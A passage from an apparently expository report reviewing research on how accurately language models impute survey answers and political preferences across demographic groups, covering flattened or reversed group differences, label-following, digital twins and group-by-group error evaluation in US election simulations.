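Flattening on this scale does most harm to small groups with distinctive views. Suppose a town has a majority of 900 people, 50% of whom support a proposal, and a minority of 100 people, 80% of whom support it. Overall support is 53%. A model that gets the overall figure right but shrinks the difference between the groups to a fifth of its true size will estimate support at 52.4% in the majority and 58.4% in the minority, overstating the majority's support by 2.4 points and understating the minority's by 21.6.

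The models were much better at reproducing group differences in people's circumstances, such as their debts and savings, than in their attitudes, such as what they think the government is responsible for. Wang and colleagues compared the two types after sorting the Pew questions by their wording.

| Real differences in the Pew panel | Median language model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, all | 76% | 92% |
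| Circumstances, 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| Attitudes, all | 22% | 77% |
| Attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The regression's lower score shows that attitudes are somewhat harder to predict from this information, but that difficulty explains only a small part of the models' failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's circumstances follow closely from their age, income and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. They call this analysis exploratory because they divided the questions by wording and did not measure how much of each answer a profile can explain. Still, preferences are attitudes, so 22% is a better guide than the overall 41.8% to what anyone imputing them can expect.

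### Reversals by religion and ethnic origin

For differences between religious groups in the Pew panel, the median ratio was 0.63 for questions about people's circumstances and 0.00 for questions about their attitudes. When a model's median ratio is zero, about as many of its imputed differences are in the wrong direction as in the right one, although many are too small to count as reversals. In the national identity survey, the median ratio for differences by ethnic origin was 0.01. The regression recovered between 0.45 and 0.67 of these religious and ethnic differences. The language models did much better on differences by income, with a median ratio of 0.71.

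Of the group differences that the models either reproduced or reversed, they reversed about one in nine. The proportion was about a fifth for age and a quarter for religion in the Pew panel, and almost half for ethnic origin in the national identity survey. In the Pew panel, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven models attributed this view to atheists more often. In the national identity survey, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models predicted the opposite. The regression didn't reverse any of the differences by ethnic origin, which suggests that the models' errors came from associations in their training text and not from the respondents' other answers.

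In each of the five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in the Pew panel. But even the best models, including the hosted ones, reproduced about 60%, compared with 82% for the regression.

Adding a profile can also reduce the average error while producing more reversals. When Llama 3.1 8B was given the respondent's profile, its average error in the differences between groups fell by 1.9 points, but it reversed 104 more of those differences. In the Pew panel, the average error fell for seven models, and five of them produced more reversals. If the true difference is 10 points, a model that imputes no difference and a model that imputes 20 points both make an error of 10. A model that imputes a 5-point difference in the wrong direction makes an error of 15, which is not much larger, but it changes which group appears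 to want the policy more.

### Label-following and the regrouping test

A model that reproduces a difference between rich and poor people may have inferred it from what each person said, or it may have relied on the income stated in the prompt. Wang and colleagues call the latter label-following: answering from the demographic label more than from the individual's other information. Ordinary imputed answers can't show which of these happened, because prompts labelled "high income" also contain the answers of people with high incomes. The regrouping test separates the label from the person:

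1. Shuffle the profiles, so that each prompt combines one respondent's eight answers with another respondent's demographics.
2. Have the model predict the hidden answers from these mixed prompts.
3. Group the predictions by the profile shown in the prompt, and calculate the differences between the groups.
4. Group the same predictions by the respondents' actual demographics, and calculate the differences again.
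5. As a baseline, take predictions that the model made without seeing any profile, and group them by the shuffled profiles. Any differences here are due to chance.

If more of the real differences appear in step 3 than in step 4, the model is following labels.

For example, respondents with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. After shuffling, the median model's predictions differed by 51 points between prompts that showed these two incomes. The same predictions differed by 2 points when grouped by the respondents' actual incomes.

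Across all questions, grouping by label reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew panel and 25% in the national identity survey. Grouping by the respondents' actual demographics reproduced 12% in both, and the baseline reproduced about 1%. The labels also accounted for most of the differences that the models reproduced with the respondents' own profiles, since 80% of these in the Pew panel and 57% in the national identity survey also appeared when a stranger's profile supplied the label.

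Some label-following is reasonable, because demographics carry information and a mixed prompt gives a model contradictory evidence. The regression, which was trained on real respondents, also followed the labels, but it drew more on what people had said than the language models did. When grouped by actual demographics, its predictions reproduced 27% of the real differences in the Pew panel and 15% in the national identity survey, compared with 12% for the language models. The evidence that language models make too little use of what people had said is therefore much stronger for the Pew questions about inequality than for those about national identity.

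Removing a label has a similar effect to swapping it. When the researchers dropped religion and four other fields from the Pew profiles, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. The regression still reproduced half of these differences from the remaining fields and the person's answers.

A common check on imputed data is whether the model reproduces known differences between groups. Label-following weakens this check because a model can pass much of it using group labels alone, without learning anything from the individuals. The model will then misrepresent people who are unlike most of their group. For example, if a low earner's earlier answers suggest that they have substantial savings, a model that follows the label will still impute a typical low earner's answers. If low earners like this are common in the sample, the model will misrepresent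 the group as well.

More information about each person may help, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2026), whose digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only demographics. But the simulations by Park and colleagues matched the real person more often when the prompts also contained interviews and survey answers, so their model used some of the additional information. Wang and colleagues expect label-following to be worse on questions from later surveys, where a person's earlier answers may be less informative.

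### Errors at the intersections of groups

A model may apply a correct generalisation about a large group to a smaller group for which it is false. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, tested for such errors using a nationally representative survey of US opinion on climate change. They gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 respondents, without any of their other answers, and had the models answer 20 of the survey's questions for each respondent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Phi-4. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the respondent's climate concern from the concern expressed in the model's answer, so a positive gap means that the model overstated the person's concern. The gaps below are in points on a 100-point scale.

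The models generally overestimated concern in the least concerned groups and underestimated it in the most concerned groups. The overall variance of the imputed answers was also 28% lower than that of the real answers.

Among White and Hispanic respondents, women were more concerned than men, but among Black respondents, they were slightly less concerned. The models imputed more concern to women in all three groups. They got the direction of the gender difference right for White respondents but underestimated its size by 3.0 points. For Black respondents, they reversed the difference, overestimating women's concern relative to men's by 4.2 points.

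Across all respondents, the models underestimated women's concern relative to men's by 2.1 points. An auditor who checked only the overall gender difference might correct this by adding 2.1 points to every woman's imputed concern. That would reduce the error for White women but increase the error for Black women, relative to Black men, from 4.2 points to 6.3.

The researchers found still larger errors when they also divided people by ideology. The models underestimated the concern of very conservative Black men by 19 points and overestimated that of very conservative Black women by 5. The directions were reversed for very conservative Hispanic people, with the models overestimating men's concern by 10 points and underestimating women's by 14.

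These last figures are based on very few people. Each respondent contributed at most 120 comparisons, one for each model and question, so the 11,951 comparisons for Black respondents came from about 100 people. Only some of them were very conservative, and splitting those by gender makes the groups even smaller. Even the 4.2-point error has a standard error of 2.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8. The slight difference between Black men and women in the survey could be noise too. The study provides stronger evidence that the models assumed women were more concerned whatever their race. Testing whether this assumption is wrong for Black Americans in general would require a larger sample.

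Kim and colleagues describe their overall result as compression, but the six models flattened some political differences and exaggerated others on the same questions. Compared with moderates, and allowing for other traits, the models underestimated liberals' concern by 2.9 points and very conservative people's concern by 7.7. This made liberals seem too similar to moderates and very conservative people too different from them.

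### Why some studies find exaggeration

In a Pew Research Center test, Chapekis and colleagues built a digital twin of each panelist from the person's demographic profile and earlier answers, had it complete new questionnaires, and compared the twins with the panelists by party, age and race. The twins mostly tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). Errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Pew has also summarised earlier studies, some of them its own, as showing that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree.

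Wang and colleagues also used members of Pew's panel and gave the models a profile and some earlier answers, but they found that group differences shrank to about a fifth of their real size. Researchers have tested some of the possible reasons why such similar studies gave opposite results.

The contents of a prompt affect the size of the imputed differences. When Kim and colleagues gave the models a person's gender but not their race, the models overestimated women's climate concern relative to men's by 13.5 points. With race included, they underestimated it by 2.1 points. A model given only one fact about a person may put too much weight on it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, adding a respondent's earlier answers made little difference. The median model reproduced 40% of the real differences in the Pew panel when given only the respondent's profile, and almost the same share when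 also given eight of their answers. The Pew twins had both kinds of information too, so the contents of the prompts probably don't explain why the two studies disagree.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that three leading models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. It tested the models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in people's access to services and other lived experience, while overstating differences by education, sex and race.

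This can be reconciled with the finding that models reproduce differences in circumstances fairly well. The circumstances that Wang and colleagues examined were mostly financial, and a person's income is a better guide to their savings than to whether they can get an appointment with a doctor. Models' accuracy may therefore depend more on how closely an answer follows from the label than on whether the question is about circumstances or attitudes. Nobody has tested this directly, though Wang and colleagues describe how to measure how much of the variation in people's answers the profile explains and check whether the models' errors vary with that amount.

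Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, which flattens every difference to zero. This doesn't show by itself that the models' group differences are worse than none, because a model that gets the overall average wrong can be less accurate than the survey average even if its group differences are perfect. Without profiles, the open-weight models tested by Wang and colleagues put 22 to 51% of the overall distribution of answers on the wrong options, and adding profiles reduced this by less than a percentage point for the median model. If a model gets the overall average right and distorts all the group differences by the same ratio, it can be less accurate than the survey average only if that ratio is negative or greater than 2.

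Models may also do better on questions that pollsters ask often. In tests by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, one digital-twin method came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. These are errors in the overall result, but errors in the differences between groups could follow the same pattern, since models have more published results by party, age and race to learn from when a question is polled often.

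Different models can distort the same comparison in opposite directions. Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' climate concern relative to other respondents by 7.5 points, whereas GPT-5 underestimated it by 2.7 points. Ratto also found that models misrepresented the same group differently on the same question. The choice of models could therefore explain part of the disagreement between Pew's findings and those of Wang and colleagues.

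The remaining explanation is how the analyst obtains the answers. Pew took one answer from each twin, while Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the models gave to every option. Taking a single answer can turn a common view into a nearly unanimous one. If the twins in two groups always give their group's more common answer, real shares of 60% and 40% become 100% and 0%, and the difference grows from 20 points to 100. If the real shares are 75% and 55%, both become 100%, and the difference disappears. Taking a single answer can thus exaggerate or flatten a difference, depending on whether the majorities of the two groups agree.

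This distortion arises when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, as feedback-tuned models often do, or when the analyst always takes the most likely answer. Taking a single answer does not cause it by itself, since answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities keep a group's share roughly the same.

Wang and colleagues suggest that taking single answers instead of probabilities might enlarge the small differences they found, but they scored only probabilities, so they did not test this. A direct test would collect both from the same model, for the same people and questions. If the explanation is right, single answers should exaggerate differences mainly on questions where the two groups' majorities disagree, and flatten them where the majorities agree.

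## Whether predictions of individuals are equally accurate for every group

Most of the errors in the previous section came from prompts with a demographic profile and, at most, a few of the person's own answers. Perhaps the only problem is that these prompts contain too little information. A model given only someone's age, race and party has to guess the rest from general patterns, and its training text may cover some kinds of people better than others. With enough information about each person, the model would have less to guess, and its predictions should become about equally accurate for every group.

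Two large studies tested this idea. One found that richer information narrowed several gaps between groups, and the other found that it barely improved accuracy.

### Smaller gaps with richer information

Park and colleagues simulated each participant several times, using different information each time. To compare groups, they calculated the simulations' accuracy within each group and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. For example, if accuracy is 74% for liberals, 71% for moderates and 68% for conservatives, the gap is 6 points.

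The table shows the gaps for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The last column gives the corresponding gap in how consistently people answered when retested two weeks later.

| Groups compared by | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
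| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

This is the best evidence that thin profiles cause unequal errors. For ideology, the reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the kind of information mattered as well as the amount. Interviews alone and survey answers alone each raised overall accuracy from 60.4% to about 69%. Survey answers cut the ideology gap to 4.5 points, while interviews left it at 6.9 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Interviews also widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. Even combining the two widened one gap, between people who attend religious services more and less often, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Accuracy differed little by gender under any condition.

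People's own inconsistency could account for much of the remaining gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a simulation is 72% accurate for one group and 68% for another, but when asked again, members of the first repeat 80% of their answers and members of the second repeat 76%. Divided by those repeat rates, the accuracies are 90% and 89.5%, and the gap almost disappears. Equal gaps in the table don't prove this happened, though. Each gap is the highest figure minus the lowest, which doesn't show which groups the figures came from, and the group with the least accurate simulations may not be the one that answers least consistently.

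The measure also can't be negative, so noise alone produces gaps. If five groups have the same true accuracy and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 2.3 points on average. One remedy is to shuffle the group labels among participants many times and see how large a gap appears by chance. For personality traits and economic games, most of the gaps Park and colleagues found were within the range shuffling produced.

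### The digital-twin mega-study

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed information about a person helps a language model predict their answers to new questions. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The 1,784 participants had each answered more than 500 questions in earlier surveys. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all of a person's earlier answers, then had it complete the new studies as that person's digital twin.

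The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins' answers distinguish people who give high answers from people who give low ones.

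| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographics and all other earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score. Hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more clearly but was still weak.

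The twins' answers were also closer to simulations from demographics alone than to the real people's answers, differing on average by 13% of the scale from the simulations and 25% from the people. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, which resembles the label-following described earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because people's answers include random variation that no twin could match. But in a similar test by Park and colleagues, the combined simulation agreed with the person more often than with a prediction from demographics, by 3.6 percentage points.

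Accuracy also differed across groups in the mega-study. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance.

### How partial dependence plots revealed the gaps

Traits such as education and income go together, so comparing simple averages would mix their effects. Peng and colleagues tried to separate them with partial dependence plots, which they made as follows:

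1. Calculate how accurate each participant's twin was, averaged over all the outcomes.
2. Turn the 14 demographic questions into 61 yes-or-no indicators, and train a statistical model called XGBoost to predict the twin's accuracy from them. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, so it can find complicated patterns.
3. Take one trait, such as education, and set it to the same level for every participant, leaving their other traits unchanged. Average the accuracies that XGBoost then predicts.
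4. Repeat this for each level of the trait, and plot the averages.

The plots for education and income rose with status, which suggests that twins are more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, other traits being equal.

Because such a plot changes only education, it can understate how inaccurate twins are for less educated people. This happens, for example, if these people also have lower incomes and low income reduces accuracy too. Changing one trait at a time can also create unlikely combinations, such as a very high household income with no employed adult, and XGBoost has few real examples of these to learn from.

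A flat plot can also hide differences in accuracy. Suppose that among conservatives, twins are 4 points more accurate for religious people than for non-religious people, while among liberals they are 4 points less accurate. If the sample contains equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the plot for religion will be flat even though accuracy differs by religion in both groups. Peng and colleagues did not plan this analysis before collecting their data, so other researchers should check whether the pattern appears in a new sample.

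The plots don't show why the gaps exist either. In the preprint *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that the model's training data represent educated people and moderates better. The gap for moderates could have a simpler cause, because the twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin that always answered 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 would have an accuracy of at least 0.83 for a person who answers between 3 and 5, but only 0.5 for a person who answers 1 or 7. If political moderates give less extreme answers, their twins will look more accurate even if the model has learned no more about them than about other people.

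### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the earlier answers were less relevant in the mega-study. Of the 500 or so questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 measured cognitive abilities, while the new studies covered subjects as varied as politics, privacy and luxury goods. Park and colleagues' simulations used survey answers about social and political attitudes to predict other attitudes. Relevance also mattered in their own results, where neither interviews nor survey answers improved on demographics for predicting how people would play economic games for real money.

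The choice of model is another possible reason, since Park and colleagues used the more recent Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives, including GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the twins' data, but the best one, GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, only slightly improved on the original results. A fair comparison would give one model both kinds of information about the same people.

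Information closely related to a question can narrow the gaps in accuracy between some groups, but having a lot of information about each person doesn't guarantee this. For example, an analyst who wants to impute views on a new tax can't assume that a personality test will help.

### Why accuracy and correlation can disagree

In the mega-study, the extra answers improved correlation by more than a third without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows the signed error.

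| | First person | Second person | Average size of error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | | |
| Twins from demographics only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Twins from all earlier answers | 3 | 5 | 1 | +1 |

The second pair of twins correctly shows which person feels less in control, so correlation improves, but each twin is still one point off. The second pair is worse for imputing a group's preferences because its errors add up, while those of the first pair cancel out.

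The results were similar for a real question on this subject in the mega-study. The extra answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Studies also calculate correlation differently. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, while the original version of the study by Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person. Correlation across questions can be high even for a generic simulation, because nearly everyone rates certain things higher than others. It therefore does not show whether the simulation can tell people apart.

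The group a model serves worst can even differ between the two measures. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a South Korean survey in which people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the answers of 74 people and had it predict those of the other 1,392. For each person, they calculated "discernment", the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones.

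| | People | Average size of error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The model's average error is highest for liberals and no higher for conservatives than for the whole sample, but its correlation is lowest for conservatives. An auditor who reported only one measure could therefore identify either group as the worst predicted, depending on the measure.

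The correlation is lower within every political group than in the whole sample. A model can achieve part of its overall correlation just by predicting different levels of discernment for conservatives and liberals, which doesn't help it distinguish one conservative from another. The low correlation among conservatives is therefore not all due to the model predicting them less accurately than other groups.

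The model also poorly reproduced which conservatives were more discerning. Choi and colleagues checked how discernment was related to other traits, such as open-mindedness and education, and scored how closely the simulated relationships matched the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.85 for everyone and 0.40 for conservatives. The conservative score is very uncertain because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.65. The training sample may explain the low score, since 74 people drawn at random would include only about 11 conservatives.

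### Accuracy by ideology in trained models

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) went beyond putting people's answers in a prompt and trained a separate model on the answers of each of 18 candidates in a Swiss election, six German parties and 21 US voters. They rewarded each model for writing a short argument and then giving the same answer as the person or party. The prompts mentioned a country but no demographic traits, so the models had no group labels to use.

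The researchers scored the models with F1. For each possible answer, such as "yes", F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of real "yes" answers that it finds. Among the Swiss candidates, models of left-wing politicians clearly scored higher than models of centrists and right-wingers. The pattern was similar but weaker among US voters, while in Germany the scores for left-wing and centrist parties were about equal.

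Neutral answers explain part of the gap in the United States. The models were worst at predicting these, and right-wing respondents gave them most often. When Berdoz and colleagues removed the neutral answers, the models predicted centrists' answers nearly as accurately as those of the left, but were still less accurate for right-wing respondents. The gap between the centre and the right also depended on how the researchers had converted the survey's varied answer options into "yes", "neutral" and "no". With a different conversion, accuracy was almost the same for the two groups.

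Berdoz and colleagues tested whether the models simply favoured left-wing positions by reversing every answer of the Swiss candidates, which turned left-wing profiles into roughly right-wing ones, and training the models again. If a preference for left-wing positions were the only cause, the two sides should have swapped scores. Left-wing candidates' scores fell to about the right's original level, but right-wing candidates' scores rose only part of the way to the left's original level. The researchers suggest that left-wing profiles may be inherently easier to learn.

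These samples are too small to show whether accuracy differs between groups. Each Swiss group had six candidates with 12 test questions each, or 72 answers. Even if we treat the answers as independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### What an accuracy gap leaves out

The models were less accurate for right-wing candidates, but they did not shift candidates to the left overall. Berdoz and colleagues placed the Swiss candidates and their models on a map with one axis from left to right and another from conservative to liberal. Models of right-wing candidates were further left than the candidates themselves, while models of left-wing and centrist candidates were further right and more conservative. Models of left-wing candidates were the most accurate, but they still differed from the candidates in a consistent direction.

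The average direction of error across all participants can be just as misleading. On 92 General Social Survey questions related to ideology, the demographic simulations by Park and colleagues were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal on average, and the combined simulations were 0.01 too conservative. These averages would be equally small if liberals came out too conservative and conservatives too liberal, as in the Swiss study. An auditor therefore needs the signed error for each group, which can't be calculated from the overall direction or from accuracy by group.

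### Countries in the 2024 European Parliament election

An election can show the direction of prediction errors, because the predicted totals can be compared with the result. *United in Diversity* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024) gave three language models descriptions of about 26,000 eligible voters from all 27 EU countries and asked whether each person would vote in the 2024 European Parliament election, and for which party. The full descriptions included demographics, political interest, left-right position and views on the EU.

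The predictions were poor, and much worse for some countries than for others. In a talk also called *United in Diversity*, von der Heyde (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, when the actual average was 49%. It correctly named the winning party in 11 countries. Its predictions were less accurate for eastern countries, especially those with Slavic languages, than for western countries with widely used languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern, while the smaller Mistral 7B often replied that it was difficult to say.

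Richer profiles helped here too, since predictions from demographics alone were even worse. But accuracy still differed between countries when the model had the full descriptions. Asking in a country's own language made turnout predictions worse in the countries tested, except Poland, where they were already bad.

Some of the inequality in turnout errors may have little to do with what the model had learned about each country. Real turnout varied more than predicted turnout, and the predictions were most accurate where turnout was high. A model that predicted 83% everywhere would be 3 points too high in a country with 80% turnout but 53 points too high in one with 30%. The smaller error would not show that the model had learned more about the first country.

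The study also can't show how accurately the models predicted individuals, because it compared predicted national totals with the election results, not each person's predicted vote with their actual vote. The descriptions came from a survey taken a year before the election. People who answer surveys may be more likely to vote than people who don't, so even perfect predictions for these respondents might have overestimated turnout. Interviewing the same people before and after an election would separate the models' errors from errors caused by the sample.

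## Measuring errors group by group

A model can be accurate on average and still fail completely for one group. If a test covers 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, a model that predicts everyone in A correctly and everyone in B wrongly has an overall accuracy of 90%. Barocas, Guo and colleagues use this example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) to explain the need for disaggregated evaluation. This means reporting a model's errors separately for each group instead of as one average. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

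Opposite errors in different groups can cancel out and leave the overall figure exactly right, as in the earlier example of flattening. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the average error across groups and the worst group's error beside any national score.

An evaluation of imputed preferences has five steps:

1. Choose the groups, and give reasons for the choice.
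2. Choose the error measure.
3. Estimate each group's signed error, with a confidence interval.
4. Compare the worst group with the average.
5. Divide the groups further, for example into the men and women of each race, and repeat.

Qi and colleagues went through all five in their study of simulated voters in three US presidential elections.

### Choosing the groups and the measure

Evaluators often choose groups that already face disadvantage, because a system that serves them badly adds to an existing injustice. They also have to decide how to identify a group's members. Barocas and colleagues warn that guessing someone's race or gender from other information leads to mistakes and imposes labels that people may reject, so asking people directly is better where possible. Some recent evaluations use long lists of groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026), for instance, recalculates all its measures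 by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

Qi and colleagues grouped people mainly by self-reported race or ethnicity, because vote choice differs between these groups, language models are known to stereotype by race, and fair representation of racial groups is a central concern of electoral law. They also grouped people by gender, age and education.

The voters were all 10,912 respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020 who had voted for one of the two main candidates and answered the necessary questions. The researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and asked which candidate the person had voted for. They left out party affiliation, which would have made the task much easier.

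The worst-group error is

max |e(g)|

where e(g) is the signed error in group g's Democratic share. In words, it is the largest absolute error among the groups examined. If three groups have signed errors of +2, −4 and +9 points, the average size of error is 5 points and the worst-group error is 9.

The researchers used differences in percentage points because a few points matter equally in an election whatever the group's starting share. Ratios can be more informative for other purposes. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The difference is only 9 points, but non-binary people are wrongly rejected ten times as often.

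### Errors in three elections

The table shows how many percentage points the imputed Democratic share was from the real one. The first two rows come from a single run of each model, and the others use the majority answer over five runs.

| | Claude 2012 | Claude 2016 | Claude 2020 | Llama 2012 | Llama 2016 | Llama 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals | 82.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 78.6% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
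| Size of error, all voters | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Signed error, men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| Signed error, high school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Claude's overall accuracy was near 85%, but it understated men's support for the Democratic candidate by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overstated women's by 3.3 to 8.6 points. These errors partly cancelled, so its total was never more than 3.1 points out. In 2020 its imputed gender gap was 3.6 times the real one, which implies that it turned a gap of about 5.5 points into one of nearly 20.

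For the 2012 election, by contrast, Llama shifted the electorate as a whole 8.3 points towards the Republican candidate, so roughly two thirds of its error for men also applied to voters in general. Subtracting the overall error from each group's error leaves the part specific to that group.

Among racial groups in 2020, both models' largest error was for Native Americans. Claude overstated their Democratic share by 13.5 points and Llama by 13.6, while both were within 1 point for Black voters. Across all six racial groups, the average absolute error was 4.3 points for Claude and 4.9 for Llama, about a third of the error for Native Americans. An evaluator who checked only Black and Hispanic voters, the groups studies examine most often, would have found no error above 5 points that year.

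The errors for racial groups were less stable than those for gender and education. Both models understated Democratic support among men and among people with a high school education or less in all three elections, but in 2016 none of Claude's errors for racial groups was larger than sampling noise could explain. Finding no clear error for one model in one election therefore gives little assurance about other elections or models.

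The models' errors may also be larger on new questions than in this study, because the models may have learned these elections' published results by race, gender and education.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Asking the models repeatedly did not reduce these errors, so randomness does not explain them. If each run had an independent 15% chance of getting a voter wrong, the majority answer over five runs would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But taking the majority only raised Claude's accuracy in 2020 from 84.7% to 84.8%. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90%. The worst-group error by race did not change significantly for either model in any election. Averaging the five answers instead of taking the majority changed no group's error by more than about 1.5 points.

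The researchers then tested the demographic labels. When told only a person's gender, Claude assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other in all 20 repetitions. Adding the rest of the profile weakened this stereotype but did not remove it. To see how much each label contributed, the researchers removed one label at a time from the 2020 profiles and ran the models again.

| Label removed | Claude, average error | Claude, worst-group error | Llama, average error | Llama, worst-group error |
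|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.1 → 5.4 | 10.7 → 6.2 | 3.8 → 2.3 | 4.9 → 3.8 |
| Education | 4.8 → 2.1 | 10.9 → 3.9 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 6.3 → 7.2 |
| Race | 4.3 → 6.1 | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.9 → 6.9 | 13.6 → 12.4 |

Removing gender reduced the worst-group error for both models, and removing education reduced it for Claude. Removing race increased the average error by about 40% for both models. Chance could explain the changes in worst-group error from removing race, and the changes in Llama's average and worst-group errors from removing education.

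The difference is probably due to how much each label adds to the rest of the profile. Men and women with the same ideology vote fairly alike, so a model that gives gender a lot of weight will exaggerate the gap between them. Race adds information that ideology and education don't. When race was removed from the profile, Claude went from being within 1 point of Black voters' Democratic share to understating it by 18.5 points. Its accuracy for individuals fell by only half a point, so checking that accuracy alone would barely have revealed the error.

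Each row of the table covers only the groups that the removed label defines, so the study doesn't show whether removing gender made errors worse for groups defined by race or education. An analyst should check for such effects before dropping a label. The study does show that deleting race can harm racial groups, even though it may seem the obvious way to treat them fairly.

The researchers also tested a fairness instruction, which told the model to "avoid systematically under-representing the voting preferences" of the person's racial or ethnic community. It worked no better. Claude's worst-group error by race rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020. In 2020 the worst-affected group was again Native Americans, whose Democratic support Claude had already overstated. The instruction implies that a racial community shares a voting preference, and Claude may have responded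 by moving people closer to the party it associates with their group. Claude's accuracy rose by 0.3 points in both years, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have approved the change.

Llama's worst-group errors by race did not change significantly. A longer prompt that told the model to consider the individual and the racial community separately did reduce some of its errors in 2012 and 2016, mainly by removing its overall shift towards the Republicans.

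The researchers also tried to correct Llama by altering its internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that separated White voters from Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and added it while the model was answering. Of the 367 votes that changed, 315 moved to the Democrat. The intervention raised the overall error from 1.4 to 6.6 points and roughly doubled the worst-group error by gender.

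### How precise an estimate for a small group can be

The error of 13.5 points for Native Americans comes from only 89 people. To find out how far chance could have affected it, give each voter a score: +1 if the model imputed a Republican voter as a Democrat, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if it was right. The signed error e is the average score. If q is the share of wrong predictions and n the number of people, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

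e ± 1.96 × √((q − e²) / n)

Suppose 15% of the predictions for this group were wrong, as in the electorate as a whole. With e = 0.135 and n = 89, the interval is about 7.5 points either way, or from 6 to 21 points. The model almost certainly overstates this group's Democratic support, but the error could be anywhere from moderate to very large. Llama's nearly identical result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because it comes from the same 89 people. The earlier surveys don't narrow the range either, because each had fewer than 30 Native American voters and the researchers left out groups of that size.

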